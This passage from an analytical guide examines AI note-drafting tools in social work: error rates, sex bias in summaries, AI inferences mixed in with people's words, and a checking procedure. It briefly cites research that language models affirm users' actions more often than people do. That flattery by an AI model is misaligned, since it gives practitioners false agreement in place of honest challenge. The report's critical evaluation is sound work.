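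| Statements in the draft | Chance of at least one error if 0.5% are wrong | Chance of at least one error if 1.5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 17% | 43% |
| 60 | 26% | 60% |
| 120 | 45% | 84% |

A social worker who receives twenty 60-statement drafts in a month should expect about five to contain at least one error at the lower rate, and about twelve at the higher rate. For 95% of such drafts to be free of errors, the tool could get no more than about one statement in 1,200 wrong.

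Errors can cluster, although the formula assumes that one wrong statement makes the next no more likely to be wrong. A misheard name can make six sentences wrong, and two minutes of bad audio can affect everything said in that time. When errors cluster, fewer drafts contain an error than the formula predicts, but those that do tend to contain several.

Fox and colleagues' audit found about 265 distinct errors in 565 notes, by one way of merging duplicates. If those errors had been scattered at random, about 37% of the notes would have contained at least one, but 31% did. The formula, which assumes random scatter, therefore somewhat overstates the risk that a note contains an error, though probably not enough to change what a reviewer should do. Because errors tend to cluster, a reviewer who finds one also has good reason to read the rest of that draft more slowly.

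The formula counts only statements that are in the draft, so it leaves out omissions. The chance that something is wrong with a 60-statement draft is therefore higher than the table shows, and based on Asgari and colleagues' counts, it could be much higher.

### Whether people's own notes are any better

Parker suggests that the drafts may be as good as an overworked social worker's own notes. That is worth testing properly, because a 30% error rate would be less worrying if social workers' own notes contained more errors. The medical evidence gives the suggestion some support on completeness and less on accuracy.

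Notes written by people contain errors too. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per consultation note. The AI notes in their own study averaged 0.4 invented sentences and 3.8 omissions. That looks slightly better, but different reviewers counted the errors in each study, and the standard of review can change the count several-fold. When they had clinicians write notes from transcripts and checked them in the same way, the clinicians' notes had slightly more invented content and fewer omissions than the AI notes.

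In the Veterans Health Administration's study, clinicians scored higher than the AI on all five recordings. By contrast, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a trial in which 18 AI notes scored an average of 37.06 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for clinicians' notes on the same appointments. The AI notes were more thorough (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83).

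A likely reason the two studies disagree is that the clinicians worked under different conditions. In the Veterans study, they wrote from a recording, and their task was to produce a good note. In the outpatient trial, they wrote their notes during ordinary practice, with the next patient waiting. Social workers are closer to the clinicians in the outpatient trial. According to the Kingston case study, they traditionally take few notes during a visit so that they can concentrate on the person, and then spend longer on the report. An occupational therapist in the Kent pilot thought the tool captured much more detail than handwritten notes would, though Beam chose the quotation.

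I wouldn't put much weight on the scores. Eighteen pairs of notes is a small sample, and both studies used versions of the same rating scale. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two people used that scale to rate the same 220 emergency department notes, and their scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

Length also affects the comparison, because a longer note has more claims that could be wrong. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, the clinicians' notes averaged 19.1 claims, about half as many as the AI notes. If 1.5% of the claims in each set were wrong, about 25% of the clinicians' notes would contain an error, compared with 43% of the AI notes. However, the shorter notes probably leave more out.

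Comparisons that check notes only against the transcript also make human notes look worse than they are. Fox and colleagues cite a supplier's own study in which reviewers found unsupported content in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes. Some of that 20% may have been true, because a doctor can write down what they saw or already knew. If a social worker noted that the fridge was empty but nobody mentioned it aloud, a reviewer using only the transcript would count the detail as invented, and would not penalise the AI draft for leaving it out. This bias matters more on a home visit, where so much of the evidence is visible, than in a clinic.

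None of these studies ran a fair test for social work. Such a test would compare drafts corrected by a worker with notes a worker wrote from memory after a day of visits, and check both against the recording and what the worker saw.

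## Bias that one summary does not reveal

A tool with a low error rate can still treat one group of people worse than another. "Bias" here means a systematic difference in how drafts describe similar needs in different groups. Suppose a woman and a man both have arthritis, walk to the shops on good days and can't leave the house on bad ones. Her draft reads, "She walks to the shops despite her arthritis," while his reads, "He has arthritis and is housebound on bad days." Both sentences are true. A reviewer who checked her draft for completeness might add the bad days, but wouldn't know whether the tool usually leaves them out for women and includes them for men.

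### The same record with the sex changed

A draft about Mrs Smith cannot show how it would have read if she had been a man with identical needs. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out that researchers can test this by giving a language model the same case twice with one characteristic changed. If the outputs differ consistently, the change caused the difference, though the test doesn't explain why the model responded to it.

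Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, applied this method to "pen portraits", short descriptions of older people's needs that social workers at one London council had written as part of care assessments. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 model to correct the spelling and then produce a copy of each portrait with the sex changed, so that "Mrs Smith" in "her one-bedroom flat" became "Mr Smith" in "his one-bedroom flat". Rickman kept only pairs whose sentences matched in number and length. Records that mentioned domestic violence or conditions such as a past mastectomy were also removed, because changing the sex would have changed the situation. This left 617 pairs, with each portrait between 200 and 500 words long.

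Four models then summarised both versions of every record at six maximum lengths. Two of the models were from 2019 (Meta's BART and Google's T5) and two from 2024 (Llama 3 and Google's Gemma). The models produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.

Rickman compared the summaries of men and women by using software to score how positive or negative each sentence was, counting words on four themes (physical health, mental health, physical appearance, and subjective terms such as "dirty" or "rude"), and counting individual words of every kind. The two versions of each record used these words equally often, so a consistent difference in the summaries had to come from the model. Comparing thousands of word counts will produce some differences by chance, so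 Rickman adjusted the statistics to allow for that.

Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma showed the most, and these are some of its counts.

| Term in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
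| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The gap in "unable" matters in England because the eligibility rules depend on what an adult is unable to do. The gap in "text" matters too. It arose because Gemma often opened a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing the man. In one pair, the man's summary mentioned a "serious fall and fractured bone in his neck", while the woman's mentioned only her "current situation and her healthcare needs". In another, the man's summary named delirium, a chest infection and Covid, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". From the notes on one 84-year-old living alone, Gemma described the man as having "no care package and poor mobility" and the woman as "independent and able to maintain her personal care".

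Rickman chose these pairs to illustrate the pattern, so most pairs probably differ less. The word "able" was also more common for men (848 against 689), which suggests that Gemma described men more plainly in general and didn't simply make them sound more ill. That could still disadvantage women, because a manager deciding who gets help looks for plain statements of need.

The differences in diagnoses came mainly from what Gemma left out of the women's summaries, rather than from invented content. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a summary named a condition missing from the record.

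The 2019 models tended to include different facts for each sex. In one pair of BART summaries, only the woman's included a sentence about "unwise decisions" over her care. "Unwise" appeared 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few for statistical significance, but Rickman argues that even one such sentence could affect how a worker responds to the woman.

The Gemma result is fairly solid for two reasons. Llama 3 summarised the same pairs without any such difference, so the swapping itself is unlikely to have caused the difference in Gemma's summaries. Rickman also repeated the test on about 400 artificial case notes and found the same contrast between the two models. The sentiment scores are weaker evidence. Both scoring tools rated Gemma's summaries of men as more negative, but the two tools' scores were barely correlated overall (0.09).

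The study doesn't show that any woman received less care, because no care manager read the summaries or made a decision from them. Rickman's concern that softer wording could lead to less or slower help is plausible but untested. The study also used short, finished written records, whereas a transcript of an hour's conversation gives a model far more material to choose from.

### Newer models and other groups

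All four models are old by late-2026 standards. Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care* reports Google's reply that Gemma was already in its third generation when the study came out. LSE noted that it was unclear which models councils were using. A council therefore can't use the study to determine whether its own tool is biased. The study shows that two models released in the same year can behave quite differently on identical records, so a good result for one product shouldn't reassure a council about another.

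A larger test of different models found almost no bias in summaries. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) reports a study with the Dutch benefits agency in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o summarised requests such as those for loans, visas and welfare payments. The researchers varied the applicant's sex, age and ethnic or national background, then masked those details in the summaries and asked the model whether to grant each request. A biased summary should have changed the answer, but the only significant effect was a small one for age in GPT-3.5. When the same models decided directly from the original requests, they favoured women, younger people and applicants described as African-American.

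That is encouraging for summarising, but the requests set out balanced arguments for and against and averaged only 120 words, which leaves a model little to omit. The oldest applicants were 65, whereas the people in Rickman's records had an average age of 82.

Interviews are closer than care records to what a transcription tool handles. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) had three small open models summarise 154 Americans' accounts of their lives, which averaged about 3,500 words, and list each person's core values. The researchers then ran the same interviews again with an added sentence stating the speaker's race and sex. All three models listed growth or self-awareness less often when that sentence identified the speaker as a Black man. One model, a later version of Llama 3, listed "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women. Llama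 3's clean result on London care records evidently doesn't guarantee that later versions will do as well on other material.

Many of the shifts were small, as Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge. Psychologists who read eight of the interviews in full found more alarming individual failures. One summary turned a Black interviewee's limited positive contact with white people into "hatred for white people". Another left out a woman's detailed account of being sexually abused as a child, possibly because developers had trained the model to avoid such subjects. Eight interviews can't show whether such failures affect one group more than others, but a social worker would want to know if a tool tends to omit anyone's disclosures of abuse.

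*LLMs Do Not See Age* (2025) reports that models preserved information about some age groups better than others, though the summaries were of medical research. None of these studies compared disabled people with non-disabled people, or people with different disabilities, which is a serious gap for a service that many disabled people use.

There are more studies of AI recommendations, but their results conflict. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), changing a patient's gender altered the urgency rating in more than 5% of emergency cases for each of five companies' models. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models on pain cases and found no reliable difference by race or sex in any of 1,386 comparisons in its larger study. However, the share of responses that gave the same reference patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to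 93% across models.

*Response to Sun and Colleagues*, a 2025 commentary on medical record-keeping, argues that familiar examples of biased medical AI don't apply to summarising notes or conversations. Huijzer and Chen's results support treating summarising as a separate task, but Rickman's show that it can be biased too. A draft that also suggests actions or services can be biased in both the summary and the suggestions.

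### Why testing takes many cases

Gemma's bias was far too small to notice in a single summary. Across 3,702 summaries for each sex, the men's had 674 more physical health terms, or about one extra term in every five or six summaries. The average summary had about four such terms for both men and women.

The word "unable" appeared in at most 7% of the women's summaries and 10% of the men's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between unrelated summaries, a council would need roughly 1,800 about each sex. A social worker who read twenty a month would take fifteen years to read all 3,600. Even then, the men and women would have had different needs, so the comparison wouldn't show whether the tool or their circumstances caused the difference. Parker similarly argues that a social worker may find low-level but persistent gender bias harder to spot than a plainly wrong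 statement.

Changing the person's gender in one record and comparing the two summaries isn't enough to show bias, because a model can give different answers to the same input. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical AI system chose a different action in 8.7% of repeat runs on identical input. If a worker changes "Mrs" to "Mr" and the new summary adds the word "complex", that word might have appeared without the change.

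This leaves the job to councils and suppliers, who can process hundreds of records. A tester would make swapped copies, run every version several times through the product with the council's own templates, and count which diagnoses, risks and words like "unable" remain in the summaries. Repeat runs of unchanged records show how much variation to expect by chance. Rickman has published the code and the artificial notes, so a council can start without using anyone's real file. Young and Matthews also recommend using several names for each ethnic group, since an effect may be specific to one name. They advise testing each set-up in use, so a supplier that changes the underlying model should test again.

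The swapped-record method can't easily handle cases in which sex or ethnicity properly matters, such as domestic abuse. If it starts from written text, it also misses the effect of poorer transcription for some speakers. It measures only the bias a model adds. *Beyond Time Saved*, an article on evaluating medical scribes, reports that clinicians' own notes were already more likely to describe patients from minority backgrounds in stigmatising terms. A summary could reproduce those terms faithfully and still pass the test.

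Telling a model to be fair does not replace testing it. The best instruction Huijzer and Chen tried narrowed the gap between groups in the models' decisions by about 27%. In *LLMs Do Not See Age*, a prompt to pay attention to age produced more detail about age, but one model also invented more content.

### What one reader can still do

A social worker can correct a slanted draft without knowing whether the slant is part of a pattern. The most useful step is to compare the severity of the draft's wording with the source, checking for both understatement and exaggeration. If the transcript reads "I can't get out of the bath without my husband" and the draft reads "needs some assistance with bathing", the draft understates the need, and the worker should restore the original severity whatever the person's sex.

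Rickman's findings indirectly support checking the summary against the record, since many of the differences in Gemma's summaries were omissions and softer wording that a reader could find that way. None of these studies tested how many a working reviewer would find. The check also requires a source to compare with the summary. According to Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*, the British Association of Social Workers recommends that practitioners keep taking notes during assessments and pay attention to non-verbal cues, which gives them a source that the software hasn't filtered.

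A social worker can also reread the draft imagining the person as the other sex or a different ethnicity. "She copes well despite her limitations" may sound odd about a man who can't cook or climb the stairs. "The family prefer to look after her themselves" may be something the relatives said, or only an assumption about Asian families. If a sentence seems strange after the change, the social worker can look for evidence to support it.

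There is less evidence that a reader can find bias by imagining the other version of a summary. This follows the logic of the swapped-record test, but the reader may share the assumption that shaped the draft. Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for social care in Wales* (2025) advises staff to look for unequal treatment, consider who the tool might have left out, and ask a colleague for a second opinion. It presents these steps as common sense and gives no evidence that they catch bias. A colleague with a different background might notice more, though that is also a guess. Finding nothing odd doesn't show that the tool is fair.

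Social workers should check separately for labels that the person didn't use. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* gives "non-compliant" and "poor historian" as examples from medical records, and warns that such terms can influence how staff see a patient and spread when people copy old notes into new ones. This reasonably supports removing unsupported labels, although the evidence comes from medicine and doesn't measure what happens when social workers look for them.

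In one of Rickman's pairs, T5's summary described a man as "reluctant to accept the application of cream" for a rash, while the woman's described her as "verbally and physically abusive". If the draft contains a word like "abusive", the worker can find out who used it and what the person did, because an earlier worker may have written it years ago about a single incident.

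## Separating what was said from what was concluded

A word like "abusive" causes trouble in a file because it looks like a fact but records somebody's conclusion. Care assessments need conclusions, since a council can't plan anyone's care from quotations alone. But a later reader has to be able to tell who reached each conclusion and on what evidence.

Suppose a social worker asks Mr Lewis, a 79-year-old widower, whether he still cooks, and he says, "I don't see the point some days." An AI-drafted assessment could deal with that remark in four layers.

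| Layer | What belongs in it | Mr Lewis's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the person said | Their own words, with the question that prompted them | Asked whether he still cooks, he said, "I don't see the point some days." |
| What the worker observed | What the worker saw, heard or smelled, without interpretation | He had shaved and dressed. There were four ready meals in the fridge, two of them out of date. |
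| What the AI inferred | Any conclusion in the draft that goes beyond its source | "Mr Lewis expresses hopelessness and is at risk of self-harm." |
| What the practitioner judges | A conclusion that a named practitioner reaches, with reasons | "He is lonely and eating too little. I don't think he is at immediate risk of suicide. When I rang to ask what he had meant, he said cooking for one, and he told me he has had no thoughts of ending his life." |

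The draft could turn the remark into a risk in small steps. A summary that drops the question might read, "Mr Lewis sometimes doesn't see the point," which could refer to anything, including being alive. More formal wording makes this "expresses feelings of hopelessness", and "some days" disappears. If the council's template has a heading for risks, the model may then put "risk of self-harm" under it. Each version is close to the one before, so only a comparison with his actual words shows how much the meaning has changed. The false report of suicidal thoughts that one social worker caught may have arisen in a similar way, though the worker's account doesn't explain it.

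Deleting the sentence isn't enough either. A widower who has stopped cooking and says he doesn't see the point might be in danger. The inference is wrong as a record of what he said, but it is a good reason to ring him. If the worker deletes it because he never mentioned self-harm, nobody will ask him about it.

The software works only from a sound recording, so it can't observe how someone looks. If a draft reads "he appeared well cared for", either somebody said so aloud or the model invented it. The practitioner's judgement is also an inference, but the practitioner met Mr Lewis and can give reasons for it. A worker who has left the software's word "hopelessness" in the file can't explain to a manager why the software used that word.

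### What councils and suppliers are asking

Lacey's (2026) briefing for the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, reports concern that some tools blur the distinction between a person's own words, the software's interpretation and the practitioner's conclusion. Contributors feared that a summary could shape a practitioner's judgement even where the practitioner remains accountable for the decision. Sign-off wouldn't prevent this, since a practitioner can sincerely adopt a conclusion that the software suggested first.

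The briefing draws on four discussions with technology suppliers, two with sector partners, and the first of SCIE's quarterly AI Practice Surgeries, a session on 5 August 2026 attended by 54 people from councils and the wider sector. Lacey writes that the briefing is "not a formal research study or evaluation". It doesn't report how many people raised each concern or describe a case in which an AI inference changed a decision. Suppliers also have products to sell, and people who attend a session on AI probably think about its risks more than their colleagues do. The briefing is decent evidence of what the sector is unsure about, but it can't show how often the feared harm happens.

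Lacey's most important open question is whether anyone should use AI transcription or summaries at all in four sensitive areas: mental capacity assessments, decisions made in the best interests of someone who can't decide for themselves, safeguarding (protecting people from abuse or neglect), and depriving someone of their liberty in a care home or hospital. Lacey also asks what safeguards such use would need, and what a practitioner should do when a person lacks the capacity to agree or object to it.

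Social work teams have started using AI tools before these questions have been answered. Beam already sells a template for best interests assessments. At CELCIS's February webinar, Stephen Morgan said that Dumfries and Galloway had started its pilot in the adult support and protection team, which deals with adults at risk of harm. Morgan chose the team partly because its work was complex and required by law, and partly because it had many vacancies. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), the national guidance that followed Lacey's briefing, is non-statutory and is presented as a foundation, with more resources expected later.

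### Whether editing a draft weakens the analysis

Even a draft with no false inferences may have a cost. CARE, a Christian policy charity, quotes Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers, who says that time spent writing "helps you make sense of what you have heard". If a computer does the writing, Reece argues, the worker misses an important part of reflective practice. Spelled out, the argument seems to need four premises:

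1. Assessing someone means working out what their situation amounts to, as well as recording it.
2. Social workers do part of that working out while they write.
3. Correcting a draft doesn't prompt the same thinking.
4. Nothing else in the working week makes up for the loss.

If all four are true, an AI draft can weaken an assessment even when the worker corrects every error in it.

Assessment involves drawing conclusions. Under the English eligibility rules, somebody has to decide whether a woman who takes a painful hour to wash is "unable" to wash, and that decision can't be found in a transcript of what she said.

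Ferguson and Leedham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, an article for the Open University, argue that social workers process their thinking through writing, including by choosing which points to emphasise and which to leave in the background. Beth Weaver of the University of Strathclyde described a stronger version of this argument at CELCIS's March webinar, *Is AI your new critical friend in social work practice?* (2026). According to Weaver, the social work academic Paul Michael Garrett holds that writing case notes is integral to making sense of a case, and that handing the task to AI risks weakening or losing this. For example, a worker who types "He manages well at home because" may realise that they have no good reason to give.

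But Reece's argument applies to the part of an assessment that explains what the facts mean, and hardly at all to the rest. Ferguson and Leedham cite a study in which daily logs showed that more than 90% of social workers spent over 70% of their time writing. Much of this must have been emails, forms and lists of who attended what.

The third premise, about editing, is the most open to doubt. Because a draft has already settled the order, content and wording, a reviewer naturally checks whether each sentence is right, but can also ask what matters, as anyone writing from scratch must. Workers probably lose very little of the benefit Reece describes if they keep the factual summary and write the analysis themselves, though they may lose most of it if they only correct the names.

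There is good evidence that little else in a social worker's week would make up for losing the thinking done while writing up a case. In a British Association of Social Workers survey cited by Research in Practice, 32% of practitioners spent no time on reflective practice in a week and another 42% spent less than an hour. For roughly three quarters of them, writing up may have been the main chance to think a case through. AI could free time for reflection, but Kerr (2023), in *In defence of human intelligence (and fallibility) in social work*, predicted that more assessments would fill any time saved, leaving less for reviewing drafts. Kerr also asked why the answer to too much paperwork should be a machine to complete it rather than fewer forms.

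### Thinking in other places

Defenders of the tools can reply that workers do their thinking during the conversation instead of while writing it up. Social workers in the Ada Lovelace interviews and in Dumfries and Galloway said they felt more present when they didn't have to take notes. Some of Morgan's staff estimated that handwritten notes had used up 30% to 40% of the time in some complex meetings. A worker who is listening properly may ask Mr Lewis what he means while he is still in the room, and careful writing later can't make up for not having asked.

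This is a strong reply if the conversations stay as long as they were, but in Swindon they got shorter. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that, with an AI tool, the average Care Act assessment conversation there fell from 90 minutes to 30, and writing up fell from four hours to one and a half. The department presents both as successes. If note-taking had used 40% of the old conversation, removing it would have left 54 minutes, so something else would have to explain the remaining 24-minute reduction. There may be a harmless reason, but workers might have asked less. The comparison is rough because it involves different councils and kinds of meeting. The figures also don't show how much of the two and a half hours saved on each write-up was typing and how much was thinking.

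Lacey's contributors described practitioners who used AI summaries after visits to structure their reflections. A social worker with ADHD, dyslexia and arthritis told Community Care about a 20-minute "conversation with myself on Magic Notes", which covered what the person had said and the worker's own thought process. The tool produced a draft in two minutes, though the worker still had to make changes. Structuring an assessment had previously taken up to a couple of days.

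That example is a better answer to Reece than the others, because the worker had done the reasoning before the software wrote anything. It also suggests that the order of these steps matters more than whether the worker types. A worker who explains a case aloud before reading a draft has a view to compare it with, which a worker who starts with the draft may lack.

AI might even improve a worker's reasoning by challenging it. *Generative AI, critical thinking and social work practice* (Gillon and Weaver, 2026), published by Iriss, a Scottish organisation that supports social services, describes three workshops with 16 justice social workers, who work with people in the criminal justice system. The participants assessed a fictional case with Scotland's standard risk tool, then tried ChatGPT on another case and discussed how it had affected their thinking. They said ChatGPT offered alternative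 perspectives and challenged their assumptions. One explained that knowing a case well can leave a worker "fixated on what you know".

This is limited support for AI drafting, because a chatbot that raises objections does a different job from a tool that produces a finished assessment. Gillon and Weaver also cite research which found that language models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, so a worker who wants a chatbot to challenge their thinking may get agreement instead.

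### Starting from a draft, and starting a career

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or account a person sees. If the draft about Mr Lewis opens with three paragraphs on his bad knee, the worker might correct every detail about the knee and still submit an assessment of his mobility, when his loneliness was the bigger problem. This can happen even to someone who checks everything, so it differs somewhat from automation bias, in which people look less hard for evidence against a machine's output.

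Nobody appears to have tested whether social workers who start from an AI draft reach different conclusions from those who start from scratch. Gillon and Weaver's workshops couldn't show this, because they had no comparison group and participants used ChatGPT on a different case from the one they had assessed without it. Weaver told the CELCIS webinar that the effect of these tools on practitioners' critical thinking is "really understudied". It wouldn't be hard for researchers to test this by showing two groups the same recorded visit, giving one group a draft with the emphasis in the wrong place, and comparing the assessments.

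The lack of evidence matters most for newly qualified staff. Lacey's contributors were particularly worried about people using AI before they had learned to record, analyse and judge for themselves. Research in Practice reports the same fear, and one of Gillon and Weaver's participants thought a newer worker might use AI as "a bit more of a crutch". Caroline Webb of the University of Birmingham pointed out at the March webinar that the first social workers who have known only AI-assisted practice are just now qualifying. It is too early to compare them with earlier cohorts.

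The available evidence comes from other jobs and measures speed. Research in Practice cites research in which less experienced knowledge workers gained the most productivity from AI, while experienced ones gained very little. If the same is true in social work, new social workers have the strongest reason to use the tools, and they will produce polished assessments before they can reliably tell a good one from a bad one. A supervisor who sees only the polished assessment may not notice that the worker needs help.

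Lacey's contributors recognised that if new staff are banned from using AI, they may use it anyway without telling anyone. A supervisor could instead ask a new worker to write a few lines of analysis before opening the draft, then discuss where the two differ. Nobody has tested that either, but it takes ten minutes and gives the supervisor some analysis that the software didn't write.

### A capacity assessment, a disclosure and a family dispute

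What was said is hardest to separate from what was concluded where the exact wording matters most, as in assessments of mental capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, a person lacks capacity to make a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to make it. The assessor has to consider whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision.

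Suppose a woman in hospital wants to go home. She says, "I'll be fine, my mum's there," and a minute later, "No, Mum's gone. I'd be on my own at night, I know that, but the carers come at eight." A draft might read, "She understands that she would be alone at night with carers visiting in the morning." Another might read, "She believes that her late mother lives with her." Both have a basis in the transcript, but they suggest opposite conclusions about whether she can weigh the risk. The best evidence is how she corrected herself, how long it took and whether her daughter prompted her, but a summary tends to omit these details.

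A recording could help a capacity assessment even if a summary of it does harm. However, a person who can't decide about going home may also be unable to consent to being recorded. If the AI-drafted summary states that the person "lacks capacity", it contains a legal conclusion that no assessor has reached.

When a child is quoted, the worker needs the child's own words and the question that came before them, because police or a court may later ask whether an adult suggested the answer. If a six-year-old says, "Daddy's game hurts," a draft might read, "She disclosed that her father hurts her." She may have been describing abuse, or rough play that went wrong. Both possibilities need careful follow-up, but the draft's wording implies abuse, and the next professional may read it before speaking to her.

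An inference can also make a risk look smaller. *AI is being used in social services* (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who drafted documents with ChatGPT. The text described a doll that someone had used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy". "Doll" was an observation, but "age-appropriate" was an inference that hid the sexual use. ChatGPT wasn't built for social work, but the error doesn't seem specific to it.

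Sometimes a summary doesn't contain what the child said, so a worker can't use it to separate the child's words from what was concluded. CARE repeats an example from the Ada Lovelace study in which a tool might refer to "fishfingers or flies or trees" when a child had been talking about their parents fighting.

When family members disagree, a less obvious problem is that a summary tends to merge their accounts into one. Suppose Mrs Shaw's son wants her to move into a care home because she has twice left the front door open. Her daughter says he is after the house. Mrs Shaw says, "I'm stopping here." A draft might read, "The family feel that residential care would be safer, although Mrs Shaw is reluctant." This attributes the son's opinion to the whole family, turns Mrs Shaw's flat refusal into reluctance, and omits the daughter's accusation.

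Lacey's contributors thought fuller records and transcripts could help resolve disputes about what people had discussed. A transcript probably could, but the summary of Mrs Shaw's meeting would more likely cause a new dispute, especially once her daughter read it. Recording each person's account under their own name would avoid most of this. The worker's view of whether the son or the daughter is right belongs with the practitioner's judgement.

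### Where people rule AI drafting out

The clearest refusal came from Victoria. Sleep and colleagues report that the state's information commissioner responded to the doll case by banning generative AI in child protection. Gillon and Weaver also rule out publicly available chatbots for casework, on the grounds that these aren't secure or confidential. That objection wouldn't apply to a secure tool approved by the council.

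British councils mostly set limits on AI by task. Morgan's council uses its tool to record conversations with children and adult protection work, but not for analysis. Sutton Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) lists voice-to-text software for writing assessments among current uses. It tells staff that AI should not replace professional judgement, but sets no separate rule for capacity assessments or safeguarding. Eichler (2026) reported in February that the Ada Lovelace researchers had found no clear consensus on the appropriate use of AI in work that the law requires councils to do.

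People disagree partly because they mean different things by "AI in safeguarding". The phrase could refer to a word-for-word transcript of a meeting or to a paragraph on how much danger a child is in, and a person might reasonably accept one and refuse the other. People also compare the drafts with different alternatives. Parker compares them with an overworked social worker's own notes, while Reece's argument is strongest when the worker has time to write.

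Ferguson and Leedham differ more deeply from Kerr on whether better software would settle the matter. Ferguson and Leedham say that AI is not yet reliable at predicting risk or reflecting the nuances of language and context, which implies that it may improve. Kerr's objection would mostly remain even if it did, because Kerr argues that these decisions depend on empathy and on a person who can answer for them. A council that keeps AI summaries out of capacity assessments because of their errors should be willing to change its mind when the error rate falls, but one that does so because the assessor needs to do the thinking would have the same reason to exclude a perfect summary.

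## What to check, and in what order

In its March 2025 guidance, *Generative AI and Social Work*, the British Association of Social Workers (BASW) asks social workers to match their scrutiny to the importance of the task. Recommendations that a tool has generated from assessment notes need closer checking than a transcript of a routine administrative meeting. BASW also warns about mistakes in names and places, and about false statements that sound plausible.

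BASW's guide lists what can go wrong but doesn't explain how to find it. Luke Geoghegan, BASW's head of policy, told Community Care that the guide was for practitioners who were encountering AI but knew little about it, so it was probably never meant to give a detailed procedure.

Matching scrutiny to the task is a good rule for sorting documents, but a routine conversation can contain one sentence that matters a great deal. Suppose a woman rings to arrange a date for fitting a ramp and asks the worker to come while her grandson is out, because he has been taking her money. The task is administrative, so the worker could skip most of the checks on the call note, but not the check on statements about harm.

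Social Care Wales tells staff to always verify important information, especially when it will affect someone's care, and to check what a tool produces for accuracy, fairness and relevance. Its guide also says that AI tools often become more accurate the longer people use them, but that isn't a good reason to relax checks. A transcription tool doesn't necessarily learn from a worker's corrections, and a supplier can replace the underlying model at any time, making the tool more or less accurate.

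For care providers in England, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) says a member of care staff must review any AI-written care plan for accuracy. It also says there is limited evidence that AI can write truly personalised plans.

The national guidance of 20 November 2026 is aimed mainly at councils. The Department for Education lists two documents, *AI in social care* and a quick guide for practitioners. The Department of Health and Social Care describes the guidance as a single national reference point covering governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, along with practical advice. When it came out, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said that organisations must take responsibility for governing and supporting the use of AI. For checking, they have to provide access to the source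 and time to use it, since a social worker can't arrange either alone. Practitioners in England should keep the quick guide to hand, and if it or their council's policy includes checks beyond the steps below, they should do those too.

### Eight steps

This order puts the errors that could do the most harm soonest near the top, but Step 1 comes first because it only works before the worker has seen the draft.

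1. Before opening the draft, write down the main points from memory.
2. Check identity, names, dates, medication and legal status.
3. Trace every statement about risk, harm, mental capacity, consent or eligibility to its source.
4. Look for what is missing: the person's wishes and strengths, disagreements, carers' views, and things seen but not said.
5. Check speakers, negations and the strength of claims.
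6. Remove the software's inferences, or adopt them and give reasons.
7. Check each action and who is going to do it.
8. Let the person correct the text.

A care assessment needs all eight. For a note of a routine meeting, steps 2, 3 and 7 are probably enough.

Nobody appears to have tested this procedure as a whole. Some steps have evidence behind them, but it mostly shows that the errors they check for do occur. That is a good reason to look for those errors, but it doesn't show how many a reviewer would find in practice.

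**Step 1**, listing what the worker remembers before reading the summary, is based mainly on reasoning. Somebody who has just read a fluent summary can't easily separate what they remember from what they have read. BASW says that writing information down helps a worker to understand a case, which is a milder form of Reece's argument. The worker should make the list soon after the visit, before the details fade. Five or six lines are enough to cover what the person wants, what worried the worker most, anything odd in the house, anything people disagreed about, and what the worker promised to do.

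There is good evidence for checking names, dates and medication in **Step 2**. BASW singles out names, and the medical audits found wrong drugs and wrong dates. Each check takes seconds because the worker can usually find the right answer in a source other than the conversation. The worker should check a drug's name against the box or the GP's list, because if the software misheard it, the same wrong word will appear in both the transcript and the summary.

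Legal status includes who holds power of attorney, whether a child is in the council's care, and whether a court has limited a parent's contact. There seems to be no research on how often drafts get this wrong, so its place on the list depends on the consequences of an error. If a draft wrongly says that a father has contact, a colleague might let him collect a child whom a court has stopped him from seeing. The social worker can check this by reading the order itself.

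**Step 3** is practical because most drafts contain only a handful of these statements. For each one, the worker finds the passage in the transcript and reads the question before it and a few lines after it. If the transcript looks garbled there, the worker plays the recording. Citations make this faster, but the worker still has to judge whether the cited passage supports the sentence. If a statement has no source, the worker removes it from the record of what was said, then considers whether it points to something that needs a phone call, as it did with Mr Lewis.

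The evidence for this step is fairly strong, because the false report of suicidal thoughts was an error of this kind and doctors judged many of GPT-4's fabrications to be serious.

Step 3 comes before step 4 because it is short, and because a false statement about abuse or suicide can set off action the same day. Step 4 arguably belongs first, since major omissions far outnumbered major inventions in GPT-4's notes, so social workers should not skip it when they are busy.

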